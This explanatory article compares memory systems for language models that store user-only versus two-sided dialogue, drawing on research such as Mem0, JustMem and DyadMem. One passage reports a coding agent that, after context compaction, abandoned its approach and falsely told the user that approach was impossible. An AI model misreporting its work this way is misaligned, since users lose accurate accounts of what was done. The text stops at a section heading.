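# Whose words get remembered when language models summarize dialogue into persistent state

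## How a conversation becomes stored memory

A large language model takes in text and produces text, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. If a chat assistant seems to remember a remark from last week, some program saved text about the remark and put it back into the model's input. This saved text is persistent state, which remains available after all or part of a conversation is no longer in the model's input. Usually a language model has condensed the dialogue into a summary, a page of notes or a list of short "facts", and later sessions use those rather than a transcript.

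A summary of a dialogue may keep what the user said and drop the assistant's answers, or the reverse. It may also keep a statement without recording who made it. A model that reads the summary a month later often has no other evidence of the conversation, so these choices affect what it treats as true about the user and the subject discussed.

### Why models need stored text

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sends the model the whole conversation each time the user writes something, with the new message at the end. The input therefore grows with every exchange, but every model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can handle in one call. An agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly and carries out the actions it requests, reaches this limit much sooner than a chat does, because every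 file it opens and every command it runs adds to the history. Long inputs also cause problems below the limit. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) points to "context rot", the decline in a model's reasoning as its input gets longer.

Many programs keep the full transcript on disk, but rereading it is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that for a coding session of 800,000 tokens, a fresh 100,000-token summary from Claude Fable 5 would cost 13 dollars and take about 26 minutes. Because the program would need another summary for the next question, agents summarize once and carry the summary forward.

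The other reason is that a new chat starts with an empty history. In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who mentions being vegetarian and later gets a suggestion of chicken for dinner. They argue that larger context windows only postpone the problem, because the same user may spend hours on programming before food comes up again, and by then thousands of tokens of code have followed the remark about diet.

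Every message in the model's input carries a role. Bolin lists four, in falling order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant. System and developer messages hold standing instructions from the company that runs the model and from whoever built the application. User messages come from the person. Assistant messages are presumed to be the model's own earlier replies, according to *Compact a response*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation. Tools also add text. When the model issues a command, the program runs it and appends the output.

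These role labels don't always show who wrote a message. Codex, for example, assigns the user role to a message about the working directory and shell that no person typed. Still, a program can look up who said what in a transcript, whereas a summary includes that information only if its writer stated it.

### Compaction within a session

Compaction replaces the older part of a long session with a summary so that the session can continue. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that seven have a model write this summary once the history passes a set length. That length is usually 90 to 95% of the context window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), though some agents compact at 50%.

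When the history reaches the threshold, the program sends it to a model with an instruction to summarize it. The summary replaces the older turns. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option for developers to keep the latest turns word for word. Work then resumes, and when the history reaches the threshold again, the model summarizes a text that already contains the first summary, so it cannot restore details that the first summary left out.

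A writer model creates the memory, and a reader model later uses it to answer or act. In compaction, the same model commonly does both jobs, so the writer of the summary is one of the two parties to the conversation.

Tirmazi and colleagues formalize the division of labor between a summary's writer and its reader. Let *X* be the items of information in the conversation, *B* the summary's maximum length, and *q* a later question. Without knowing *q*, a condenser (the writer) turns *X* into a message Cond(*X*) no longer than *B*. An interpreter (the reader) then answers *q* with Int(Cond(*X*), *q*). Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest *B* that keeps the error below a chosen level equals the problem's one-way communication complexity, which is the fewest bits that someone holding *X* must send, in a single message, to someone holding *q*.

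The theorem does not mention speakers, but it has implications for whose words a summary can leave out. A summary is adequate only for a particular range of questions. If a writer model produces a summary to answer questions about the user's preferences, it can omit the assistant's explanations without loss, but the summary will be inadequate if someone later asks a question that depends on one of those explanations.

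*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction removes 90 to 99% of the tokens and that the model's choice of what to keep can differ from run to run. One summary of a dialogue may therefore include the assistant's objection while another summary of the same dialogue omits it. In a stress test, Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items into the context of Anthropic's compaction service and announced that the only later questions would be whether a given item was among them. Answers from the summary were close to random guesses, far worse than those from a Bloom filter (a compact data structure built for such questions) of the same size. A long list of arbitrary items is about the hardest thing to summarize, so the result shows more about the risk of losing isolated details than about how well compaction preserves ordinary conversation.

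The original role labels can be lost when a summary is put back into the model's context. *RECAP* (2026) trains agents to work with compaction. The model writes a handoff summary and the program inserts it as a new user message, so anything left of the assistant's words is labeled as the user's. One of the agents in *Harness Engineering* puts the user's earlier messages back beside the summary, so the model sees the user's original wording but only a paraphrase of the assistant's.

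*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) lists users' complaints, including that agents "mistake who said what" after compaction. These are anecdotes from practitioners, and no rate is given. The model that reads the summary may not notice the gap. *CliffCompaction* (2026) argues that if most of a summary is correct, the model treats it as complete and does not go back to check.

Outsiders cannot always check whose words are stored. OpenAI's compaction service returns an encrypted item that its guide describes as opaque and not meant for people to interpret. A sample output in the documentation keeps the user's message in plain text beside that item, but outsiders cannot see what the item retains of either speaker's words.

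### Extraction, consolidation, retrieval and insertion across sessions

The other route carries text from one session to the next. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), almost all modern memory systems share three operations, which surveys call formation, management and retrieval. For a chat assistant, this means extracting statements, consolidating them and later finding the relevant ones. The program must then insert those statements into a new prompt.

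Memory extraction turns a conversation into short standalone statements. Mem0, the system that Chhikara and colleagues built, gives a model the newest pair of messages, typically one from the user and the assistant's reply, along with a running summary and the ten preceding messages. The model returns candidate facts from the new pair. Its input includes both speakers' words, but whose words are stored depends largely on the instructions. The extractor in *Selective Forgetting* (2026) receives each turn with a role label and follows different rules for each speaker. From the user's turns it takes preferences, goals, skills and relationships. From the assistant's turns it takes facts about the user that the assistant mentions or confirms, and the assistant's own claims and recommendations. Without the rule covering the assistant's own claims, its corrections would usually not be stored, because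 they are usually statements about the world and the other rules cover facts about the user.

*Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) found that an extractor reading a longer stretch of dialogue drops the less prominent facts or merges several into one entry, even when its prompt forbids merging. The same prompt requires every entry to have a source label, which is a field or phrase stating who said or did the thing recorded.

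Consolidation rewrites and merges the statements into lasting items in the memory store, which later sessions draw on. Mem0 looks up the ten stored items most similar to each candidate, and a model then chooses whether to add the candidate, update an old item with it, delete an item that it contradicts, or change nothing. In *Thinking Ahead* (2026), a model merges related facts whenever fifty new ones have accumulated. A claim and the reply to it concern the same topic, so a search for similar items will tend to bring them together. The model may then merge two people's statements into a sentence with one subject, or treat the reply as a contradiction and delete one of them. Items already in the store are also at risk. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial assistants in August 2024 and found that ChatGPT tended to overwrite important details as the chat went on.

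Chat memory systems commonly retrieve items for a new question by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and selecting the stored items closest to the question. *Thinking Ahead* searches only the extracted facts and uses the conversation logs only for extraction, so it cannot retrieve a remark that the extractor missed. Retrieval may also miss a saved assistant reply if the new question resembles the user's statement more than the reply.

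Insertion pastes the chosen items into the prompt. They appear as statements without the roles of the messages they came from, unless the items include source labels.

Wu and colleagues found that storing whole rounds, each a user message with its reply, led to better answers overall than condensing them into facts about the user. Storing facts worked better for questions that combine information from several sessions, which is a fair reason to keep extracting them.

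### One dialogue and four possible memories

An invented dialogue makes the possible damage easier to see. A user writes, "I think I'm allergic to penicillin, I had a rash as a child". The assistant answers that many such rashes are not allergies and that a test can tell. The user replies, "Perhaps, I'll ask about a test". A memory system might leave any of these behind:

| What the store holds | What went wrong |
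|---|---|
| "User thinks they may be allergic to penicillin because of a childhood rash. Assistant said many such rashes are not allergies and a test can tell. User answered 'perhaps' and plans to ask about a test." | Nothing: a faithful two-sided note |
| "User is allergic to penicillin." | Omission of the assistant, and a lost hedge |
| "User suspects a penicillin allergy after a childhood rash, but believes that many such rashes are not allergies and that a test can tell." | Misattribution |
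| (nothing) | Omission of both speakers |

Omission of a speaker means the store keeps nothing of what that person contributed on the matter. Misattribution means a stored item credits a statement to someone who neither made nor endorsed it. The third note would be a reasonable record of the user's view if they had replied "You're right, it probably wasn't an allergy", but their "Perhaps" did not endorse the statement.

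A hedge is lost when memory software stores a tentative remark as a plain fact. The second note, for example, drops "I think" and "perhaps". In tests reported in *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), two memory products turned tentative remarks into flat assertions every time, while a store that kept the original wording never did.

The second note leaves out what the assistant said and drops the user's hedge. These faults can occur separately, so fixing one may not fix the other. "User thinks they may be allergic to penicillin" has only the first fault, and "User is allergic to penicillin; assistant suggested a test" has only the second.

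The notes also contribute to two kinds of belief, where "belief" means whatever the reader model will assert or act on. Beliefs about the user include the childhood rash, the suspicion of an allergy and the plan to ask about a test. Beliefs about the world include the assistant's two points, that many such rashes are not allergies and that a test can show whether one is. A capable reader model may well know both points from training even if a note omits them, but the second note makes the matter seem settled, so the model has no reason to raise them. The model also can't learn from training that this user has already heard the points and answered "perhaps".

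A user's report of a rash after taking penicillin does not establish that they are allergic to it. Storing "User is allergic to penicillin" turns the report into a diagnosis, and a model that relies on it may steer the user away from a suitable drug. Storing nothing carries the opposite risk, since a model with no record of the rash may suggest penicillin without asking.

### Keeping the words and keeping the framing

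A note can preserve everything a speaker claimed and still be written from the other speaker's point of view. For example, one note might read "User still suspects a penicillin allergy, although the assistant explained that many such rashes are not allergies and that a test can tell", and another "User reports a possible penicillin allergy; the assistant raised doubts, claiming that many such rashes are not allergies and that a test can tell". Both credit each speaker correctly and keep the hedge, so a count of surviving claims would give them the same score. But the first makes the user look stubborn, while the second makes the assistant's explanation look like a claim that still needs proof.

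Woolford and Suzuki describe a summary as a new text that restates matters "in another voice", which can change what seems settled and how much caution seems due. In a coding session they studied, the agent had chosen an approach to its task, but after the first compaction it built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. The researchers reran the session from that point 35 times with each of three compaction methods. One method keeps all the user's messages and all the agent's visible prose verbatim. With it, the agent kept to its earlier direction about twice as often as with either alternative, one of which was an ordinary model-written summary. This is a single case, and the verbatim method also gives the agent a tool for searching the old session, so the preserved text may not be the only cause of the difference.

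User messages stored verbatim keep the user's wording, but extracted facts are in the wording of the model that writes the memory, even when every fact comes from something the user said. In compaction, that model is commonly the same one that generated the assistant's replies.

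## The case for storing mainly what the user said

A model that writes a memory chooses the wording, and if it can also save its own earlier replies, it supplies part of the content too. User-only extraction prevents this by saving facts from the user's turns and ignoring the assistant's. From the penicillin dialogue, it might save "User thinks they may be allergic to penicillin because of a childhood rash, and plans to ask about a test". It would omit the assistant's remark that many such rashes are not allergies. Defenders can accept that loss because the remark was about rashes, and they want the memory store to describe the user.

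### The user as the authority on the user

People usually know their own plans, tastes and past better than a chat assistant does. In an ordinary chat, the assistant learns about the user only from the user's messages, so its statements about the user are either repetitions or guesses. The repetitions are unnecessary if the user's statements are already stored, and the guesses shouldn't be stored as facts.

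If the user's message is the model's only source on the user, a store that keeps the message loses nothing about the user by dropping the model's reply, however long the reply is. In information-theoretic terms, let *U* be a fact about the user, *M* the user's message, and *R* the reply that the model generates from *M*. Since *R* depends on *U* only through *M*, the conditional mutual information *I*(*U*; *R* | *M*), which measures how much *R* adds about *U* for someone who already has *M*, is zero.

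Real systems meet these conditions only roughly. An extractor keeps a condensed version of *M*, so a reply may restate a detail that the extractor missed. An agent with tools also gets information from them. Mem0's migration guide gives the example "I've booked your flight for March 3rd", which contains a date that the user may never have typed. The argument is strongest for plain conversation and weakens as the assistant does more on the user's behalf.

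Some software ranks its sources by this kind of authority. In a prompt for the Firefox browser, Mozilla instructs a model to derive memories from browsing, searches and chats and to score each memory from 1 to 5. An explicit statement by the user can score a 5 and a recent chat a 4, but recent browsing alone typically gets no more than 1. LangChain, which publishes tools for building agents, applies a similar ranking when a model reads memory, instructing it to trust the user's message over a stored memory that conflicts with it.

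The user can speak with authority about the childhood rash, but not about whether it was an allergy. The extraction prompt in *AtomMem* (2026) handles this by requiring explicit attribution of subjective content, as in "The user believes...", so that the user's opinion can be stored without being recorded as fact.

### Length, and what a model can generate again

When space is limited, it makes sense to use it for what only the user can supply. Assistant replies are often much longer than the messages they answer, and many contain general knowledge. If a user asks about childhood rashes again next year, a model can write a new explanation, and a newer model may write a better one, but no model can regenerate the fact that this user had a rash as a child.

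Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JustMem*, built a memory system on roughly this principle. It writes short "cards" of about 19 tokens each from the user's side of the conversation. They tested it on LongMemEval, a benchmark from Wu and colleagues with 500 questions about long chat histories. JustMem answered 83% of the questions correctly using about 1,700 tokens per question, while a model that read the full history answered 77% correctly using about 112,000. Any compact memory would achieve much of that reduction in tokens, though, and none of the reported comparisons adds assistant text to the cards, so the result does not show how much the user-only rule contributes.

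The argument that a model can regenerate what it said works for explanations but fails for specific things it made. A model asked again for a week's meal plan will produce a different one, which doesn't help a user who has already bought groceries for the first. Chen and colleagues recognize this, and give code, detailed plans and structured outputs as examples of content that a short card cannot preserve faithfully.

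### How a guess can become a fact about the user

Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe without cheese, and the assistant begins its answer with "Since you're lactose intolerant". The user, who simply dislikes cheese, copies the recipe without comment. An extractor that accepts both speakers' words saves "User is lactose intolerant". A month later, a model reading the user's saved facts recommends lactose-free milk and mentions the intolerance again. The extractor now has a second conversation that appears to confirm the first, though the user has never said anything about lactose.

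Experimenters have found that models can attribute their own words to the user, and here the memory system makes that mistake permanent. Requiring a topic to recur before storing it may not help. MemoryPlugin's *Smart Extraction*, a guide from a company that sells memory software, describes a profile that includes a topic only if it appears in at least three conversations. If the assistant's own mentions counted toward the three, the lactose intolerance could be included even if the user never mentioned it.

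The strength of this argument depends on how much worse a false memory is than a missing one. Let *p* be the probability that a candidate item is true, *B* the benefit of storing it if it is true, and *H* the harm of storing it if it is false. Storing the item does more good than harm on average when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or *p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*). If a false item does four times as much harm as a true one does good, the system should store only items that are more than 80% likely to be true. A user's statement "I'm vegetarian" probably meets that threshold, while the assistant's unprompted guess that someone is lactose intolerant probably doesn't.

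Developers disagree about whether it is worse to store something wrongly or to miss something. *MemReader* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to decide what to save, and penalized wrong final decisions to store something most heavily because they pollute the memory directly. According to MemoryPlugin, Mem0's current extractor is instructed to do the opposite and extract when uncertain. The reasoning is that software can remove a duplicate later but cannot recover a fact that was never saved. That reasoning is sound for duplicates, but deduplication will not remove a false statement about the user.

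The formula does not include the speaker, so an extractor could in principle estimate *p* for every statement regardless of who made it. But a model that makes a wrong guess in a reply may also rate that guess as plausible when it extracts memories from the reply. The role label is much easier to use, since the program has it before extraction begins and can remove the assistant's turns without relying on a model's judgment.

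### Keeping to what a person disclosed

Even an accurate record may contain things a company should not keep about someone. People who tell an assistant that they are vegetarian can expect it to remember that, but they may not expect their profile to contain its speculation about their health, income or state of mind. They can also check a profile more easily if it contains only what they disclosed, because they should recognize each item as something they said.

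Mozilla's prompt comes close to this standard. It requires one to four pieces of evidence for each memory, copied verbatim from the user's records, and forbids the model to "imagine actions without evidence". The model should therefore write "looked for" rather than "bought" unless the purchase is explicit. The prompt also excludes sensitive subjects such as health and finance, even if the user raised them, so Firefox should not remember the penicillin conversation.

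User-only extraction does not meet the standard by itself. A model can infer an illness from a user's questions alone. Users also paste in material about other people. MemoryPlugin gives the example of a user who submits a friend's résumé for review, which an extractor could mistake for the user's own. To keep such material out of the user's profile, MemoryPlugin separately checks whom the information is about.

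### Selecting by speaker and selecting by subject

Published extraction prompts that look user-only often restrict whom a memory is about, not whose messages it comes from. *SGMem* (2025) gives the model messages from both speakers and has it extract "explicit personal facts" about the human user, without inference or speculation. LightMem, another memory system, has a similar prompt, reprinted in *Auto-Dreamer* (2026). It has the model go through "every user message in order" and extract all possible facts about the user, so it restricts both the source and the subject.

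A speaker rule stores what the user said, while a subject rule stores what is about the user. If the assistant says "Since you're lactose intolerant", a subject rule may store the claim, but a speaker rule keeps it out. If the user writes "The new tax rules start in April", a speaker rule can save the sentence, but a subject rule would normally drop it. Keeping a model's guesses out of the profile therefore requires a speaker rule. A subject rule is enough if the aim is only to keep general knowledge from filling the store.

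### Mem0's penalty and its later change of policy

Mem0 is the best-known example of a system that selects memories by speaker, though it never did so everywhere and has since moved away from the practice. MemoryPlugin reports that Mem0 has separate extraction prompts for different roles, and uses the user-only prompt to warn the model "YOU WILL BE PENALIZED" if it includes information from assistant or system messages. MemoryPlugin takes this threat as a sign of how often extractors attribute statements to the wrong person. As an example, it contrasts "User was recommended Osteria Francescana" with "User stated they love Osteria Francescana".

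The threat is only an instruction, and the model still receives the text it is told not to use. A program that removed the assistant's turns first would not depend on the model following the instruction.

Other Mem0 prompts had no such rule. According to Mem0's documentation page *Introduction to Custom Fact Extraction Prompt* (2025), a developer's custom prompt processes both user and assistant messages. *Self-Evolving LLM Memory Extraction Across Heterogeneous Tasks* (2026) reprints a version that draws on "the user and assistant messages only" and asks for facts and preferences about the user. This is a subject rule, and "only" excludes system messages. An experiment that used Mem0 may therefore have tested any of several policies.

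In 2026 Mem0 began storing facts from the agent by default. According to its migration guide, the old system often ignored statements by the agent, such as the one about the booked flight, and stored only what the user had explicitly stated. The new algorithm treats facts from the agent as "first-class memories", and Mem0's *The Token Efficient Memory Algorithm* adds that it stores them "with equal weight". The Commonplace project's review of the open-source code, last checked on May 30, 2026, found that the active prompt now extracts from both speakers' messages. The same release ended the automatic updating and deletion of old items that Chhikara and colleagues had described, so a mistaken item now stays in the store unless someone removes it.

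Mem0 reports that the new algorithm raised its score for recalling assistant statements on LongMemEval by 53.6 points. Its examples are mostly of agents that confirm actions, give recommendations or share information, cases where the assistant says something the user doesn't. Mem0 has dropped the user-only default but added ways to keep the speakers apart. According to its changelog, search results now include an "attributed_to" field, and developers can write separate extraction instructions for the agent's memories.

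### JustMem: user-side cards with a route back to the transcript

Chen and colleagues apply the speaker rule more strictly than Mem0 did, and rely on the transcript for everything else. After each session, a model reads only the user's side and writes roughly eight cards, each linked to the conversation it came from. When a question arrives, the model is called again to decide whether the short cards are likely to be enough. If the question seems to need the original wording, the program finds the most relevant cards, follows their links and adds the source conversations to the reader model's input.

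LongMemEval includes 56 questions about things the assistant said. The cards alone were enough for 18 of them. With the transcript available on demand, JustMem answered 53 correctly and missed the other three because it didn't find the right conversation. The user's words were usually enough to find the assistant's, presumably because a request and its answer share a topic.

Chen and colleagues also tried adding a source conversation for every question. This raised the number of correct answers about assistant statements to 52, but it didn't help on the other 444 questions, where the published percentages imply 351 correct answers with the extra text and 354 without it. It also more than quadrupled the text that the reader model had to process. This is good evidence for keeping assistant text out of the default memory, although the added conversations also contained the user's words, so their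 length may have cancelled any gain.

The design reduces privacy because the company must keep the transcripts. Chen and colleagues list the links back to source conversations among the system's risks. The design also depends on recognizing when to open a transcript. "What was the third recipe you gave me?" plainly refers to an earlier reply, but "Can I take amoxicillin?" doesn't. The model that decides whether to open the transcript receives only the question and its date, which give it no particular reason to look for what the assistant once said about penicillin and rashes.

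Chen and colleagues exclude the assistant's words because they come from an assistant. They count both participants as users in LoCoMo, a benchmark of conversations between two people, and so extract from what both say.

### MemReader: assistant content that the user took up

Kang and colleagues take a middle position in their prompt for the smaller of the two extraction models they released. They ask for memories "from the perspective of user", meaning what the user would plausibly remember. The model may take factual content from the assistant's messages only if the user "acknowledged or responded to" it. Under this rule, the model could store the assistant's suggestion of an allergy test, which the user answered, but not its unprompted guess about lactose, which the user ignored.

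The "responded to" condition is loose, since "No, that's wrong" and the "Perhaps" in the penicillin dialogue both count as responses. It therefore doesn't prevent misattribution, and writing from the user's perspective may even make it more likely.

For the larger model, Kang and colleagues generated training examples with a prompt containing the opposite instruction, "Do not distinguish between the user or the assistant". The two models still did about equally well on LongMemEval's questions about assistant statements. The smaller answered 42 of 56 correctly and the larger 41, compared with 15 for Mem0 in the same table. The two MemReader models differ in size and training, so this is a weak test of the acknowledgment rule, but it gives no sign that the rule reduces recall much.

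### ChatGPT's record of recent chats

Much of what is publicly known about the text behind ChatGPT's memory comes from outside analysis. In May 2025, Willison, a software developer, described how ChatGPT inserts a summary of past chats at the start of each new one, and passed on a prompt that gets the model to print it. That month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published his findings in Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025). One section of the memory text covered about 40 of his latest conversations. He lists its contents as a timestamp, a summary of a few words and all the messages the user typed, with no mention of the assistant's replies.

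If that was the whole block, a later session received the user's messages verbatim and, at best, a few words about the assistant's. If a user had argued for a mistaken idea over ten messages, the record would have contained all ten without the assistant's corrections. These are one researcher's observations from May 2025, and OpenAI may have changed the format since.

The text ChatGPT stored around the user's own words did not follow the disclosure principle, because it included a model's interpretation of the user. Rehberger also found numbered statements about himself with labels such as "Confidence=high". Willison's summary included the remark that he "sometimes adopts a lighthearted or theatrical approach", which is a model's judgment of his manner.

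OpenAI's own descriptions are more general. Its announcement *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), updated in June 2025, says that ChatGPT refers to recent conversations to personalize its answers. OpenAI's current help page describes settings for a memory summary, saved memories and chat history, and mentions that ChatGPT may create "new remembered information from chats". That phrase could equally describe a record of the user's messages or of both sides of the conversation.

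### Coding agents keep instructions and summarize the work

In a coding session, the user's messages are mostly instructions, and an agent that loses one may spend an hour on the wrong task. Codex's local compaction routine keeps recent user messages verbatim, up to about 20,000 tokens, and replaces the assistant's turns with a model-written summary. That limit is roughly 15,000 English words, enough for all the typed instructions in many sessions, although a long pasted error log can use it up quickly.

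This method quotes the user and paraphrases the assistant, whereas a strict user-only store keeps nothing from the assistant. Treating the two differently is easier to justify for a coding agent than in a chat, because the agent's main product is code, which stays on disk for it to reread. But the agent's reasons for rejecting an approach usually aren't in the files, so they are lost unless the summary includes them.

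The local rule may not apply when Codex uses OpenAI's encrypted compaction service instead. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, has described a similar priority. The program first clears old tool output and then summarizes the conversation, preserving the user's requests and important code, though detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost. Anthropic's developer service also has an option to keep the latest turns word for word, but it protects recent text from either speaker.

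### Replies that mean nothing without the turn before them

A user who answers a proposal with "yes, do that" has made a decision, but those words alone don't show what it was. The information-theoretic argument fails here because it applies only when the assistant's reply comes after the user's message. Suppose an assistant offers two airline seats in random order and the user answers "the second". The answer alone reveals nothing about whether the user prefers the window or the aisle, but the question and answer together show which. Given the answer, the question therefore carries one bit of information about the user.

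Designers who restrict extraction often let the model read more than it may extract from. *MemCode* (2026) marks some lines as background, to be used only for understanding. *D-Mem* (2026) does the same with earlier messages and requires a speaker and a timestamp for every fact. Both separate old text from new in this way, but a user-only system could treat the assistant's turns the same way. In JustMem, the model that writes the cards sees only the user's turns. If the user says "yes" to a proposal from the assistant, JustMem can recover the proposal later from the transcript only if it wrote a card for the "yes" and a search finds that card.

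Many extractors would not record that someone accepted a suggestion. The prompt in *MemCode* has the model ignore "short reactions", and the one in *AtomMem* treats acknowledgments as noise. Kang and colleagues show a case in which a woman thanks a friend for a suggestion and promises to try it. The extractor searches the store and finds that the suggestion was a hiking trail called Fox Hollow. Because the recommendation is already stored, the extractor discards her message as a pleasantry, and her decision to try the trail is lost.

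Searching the store doesn't solve the problem for a user-only system either. In another example from Kang and colleagues, a user chooses "Plan B", and the extractor finds an earlier memory of the user describing plans A, B and C. If the assistant had proposed the plans, the extractor would not find them in a store of user statements.

A summarizer can use the assistant's turn to work out what a short reply refers to, but this also puts the assistant's words into a statement about the user. Suppose the assistant writes, "You won't need this money for ten years, so I'd move it into a stock fund", and the user replies, "yes, do that". "User decided to move the money into a stock fund" is a fair record. "User won't need the money for ten years" may be true, but the user may have agreed to the fund without thinking about the ten years.

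## The case for storing both sides, with each statement credited to its speaker

Crediting each statement to its speaker fixes the problem with the ten-year assumption. The note could read "Assistant proposed a stock fund, assuming the user won't need the money for ten years. User agreed to the move." A later model can then trace the assumption to the assistant and check it with the user. People who favor two-sided memory want the whole store written this way. They see it as a record of what happened between two parties, and a description of one party as only part of that record.

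### What a user-only store loses

Suppose a user says their lease lets them sublet and pastes in the text. The assistant points to a clause that requires the landlord's written consent, and the user answers, "OK, I'll email him." User-only extraction might save "User's lease allows subletting" and "User plans to email the landlord". A month later, the user asks for help advertising the flat. A model that reads only those two items has no reason to check for consent, but one that also reads "Assistant pointed out that the lease requires written consent" can ask whether the landlord agreed.

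Both user-only items accurately record what the user said, but a disputed claim should be treated differently from one that nobody has examined. A challenge can also strengthen a claim. If the user had replied by quoting an amendment that dropped the consent clause, their claim would have survived the challenge, and a later model could rely on it more.

Users also come back to ask about the assistant's recommendations and promises, such as "Which hotel did you say was quiet?" The information-theoretic argument for user-only storage does not apply to these questions, because it concerned facts about the user. A store that keeps only the user's message *M* leaves uncertainty about the assistant's reply *R*, measured by *H*(*R* | *M*). This is zero only if the message could have led to just one reply, and a chat model can usually give many.

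Even a wrong answer can be worth keeping. If an assistant gave someone the wrong deadline for a tax form, that person may still be planning around it. A later model that has the right date can warn them only if the store records what the assistant told them.

Agreed ways of working are also worth remembering, but they are a weaker reason to store both sides. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that each serve one user over 25 sessions. Of 360 tasks that required the agent to act, 303 depended on both personal information and a procedure from earlier sessions, and later requests did not repeat these details. With an oracle memory, the agent completed 84% of the tasks that used tools, compared with 22% using Claude Code's own memory. However, the simulated users state each procedure when it first comes up, so a store of only the user's statements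 could keep it. The assistant's side is necessary only for procedures that the assistant worked out and the user accepted.

### LongMemEval's questions about what the assistant said

LongMemEval, by Wu and colleagues, has a question type called "single-session-assistant". A system processes a long chat history one session at a time, then answers a question about something the assistant said in one of those sessions. Wu and colleagues noted that earlier benchmarks for long-term memory did not test this.

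The researchers also ran a pilot on two commercial products in the first half of August 2024. Annotators typed histories of three to six sessions into ChatGPT and Coze, a platform for building chatbots, and then asked 97 questions in new sessions. ChatGPT answered 58% correctly with GPT-4o and 71% with GPT-4o-mini, while Coze answered 33% with GPT-4o and 25% with GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4o answered 92% correctly when it could read the whole history. The researchers left out questions about what the assistant had said because, they wrote, the products "do not remember any information given by the assistant", so the gap between the products and GPT-4o with the full history comes entirely from other questions.

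More recent results on the 56 assistant questions vary widely, from Mem0's 15 correct answers to JustMem's 53.

Many comparisons of memory systems would not reveal such differences. In *Learning User-Aware Recall*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored their retrieval method at 81.5% on LongMemEval, ahead of SimpleMem at 75.9%, LightMem at 75.2% and Mem0 at 57.4%. They tested five question types but left out the one about the assistant's statements, so a system that stored nothing the assistant said would lose no points for it. Even on the full benchmark of 500 questions, a system that missed all 56 questions about the assistant's statements could still score 88.8%.

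The question type tests only whether a system can recover something the assistant said. A system could pass even if it stored the assistant's statement as the user's, or kept a correction without the claim it corrected.

### DyadMem's six kinds of memory

*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) specifies what a memory should take from each speaker. Its benchmark, published in October, has 3,065 synthetic chat histories with 50,961 sessions and 61,210 questions. GPT-5.4 generated the dialogues, and nine reviewers checked both the dialogues and the reference memories, which are the items a good memory system should extract. The annotation instructions define six types of memory and restrict which speaker's turns can produce each.

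| Type | What it records | Turns that may produce it |
|---|---|---|
| user_profile | The user's attributes, preferences, relationships and habits | User |
| fact | Stable information about other people or things, as the user stated it | User |
| episodic | Something that happened, such as a request, a decision or a piece of advice | Either |
| agent_identity | How the user wants this assistant to behave from now on | Assistant |
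| agent_method | A reusable procedure for the assistant to follow | Assistant |
| agent_knowledge | A rule of judgment the assistant formed through experience | Assistant |

The agent_identity type covers what the user explicitly requires of the assistant, yet the instructions do not allow memories of this type to come from user turns. If a user writes "from now on, lead with the answer", the memory would have to come from an assistant turn, even though the words are the user's. A memory's type therefore does not reliably identify its source.

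Many episodic entries name the speaker. In one session that Tao and colleagues reproduce, 7 of the 23 reference memories record something the assistant said or wrote, such as a line it proposed for job interviews. One of the benchmark's questions is about what that line has in common with an earlier explanation from the assistant, and a system that extracted memories only from the user's turns would have saved neither the line nor the explanation.

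Tao and colleagues tested 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and four proprietary ones. In the capture test, a model reads one session and extracts memories from it. The researchers then measured how well each model answers questions, first with the relevant reference memories in its input and then with up to 16 items from the store it had built.

| Model | Reference memories captured | Correct answers with reference memories | Correct answers with its own store |
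|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 19% | 95% | 75% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17% | 94% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 13% | 96% | 70% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 18% | 92% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20% | 93% | 66% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 14% | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8% | 95% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 15% | 92% | 55% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16% | 93% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16% | 90% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 91% | 47% |
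| Qwen3.5-27B | 16% | 92% | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 88% | 44% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 24% | 85% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15% | 91% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16% | 85% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 8% | 89% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 14% | 90% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 79% | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12% | 90% | 23% |

On average, the open-weight models captured 15.1% of the reference memories and the proprietary models 18.3%. These rates are low partly because the reference set is very inclusive. The instructions call for a memory whenever a turn contains a concrete request, suggestion, decision or result. Kimi-K3 captured under a fifth of the set and could still answer three quarters of the questions. The last column also depends on how often a model declines to answer. Gemini-3.1-Pro captured the most memories but declined to answer 42% of the questions.

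How well models captured memories varied more by memory type than by topic. Tao and colleagues report capture as an F1 score, which combines the share of reference memories captured with the share of extracted items that were valid. The average over the 20 models was 52% for agent_identity, 50% for agent_method, about 25% for fact and 16% for episodic. Models were much better at saving standing rules for the assistant than at recording what happened. The low episodic score matters to anyone who wants to retrieve an old recommendation, because the instructions classify one-off advice as episodic. But that score covers both speakers, so it doesn't show whether models drop the assistant's contributions more often than the user's.

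### The gain from combining user and assistant memory

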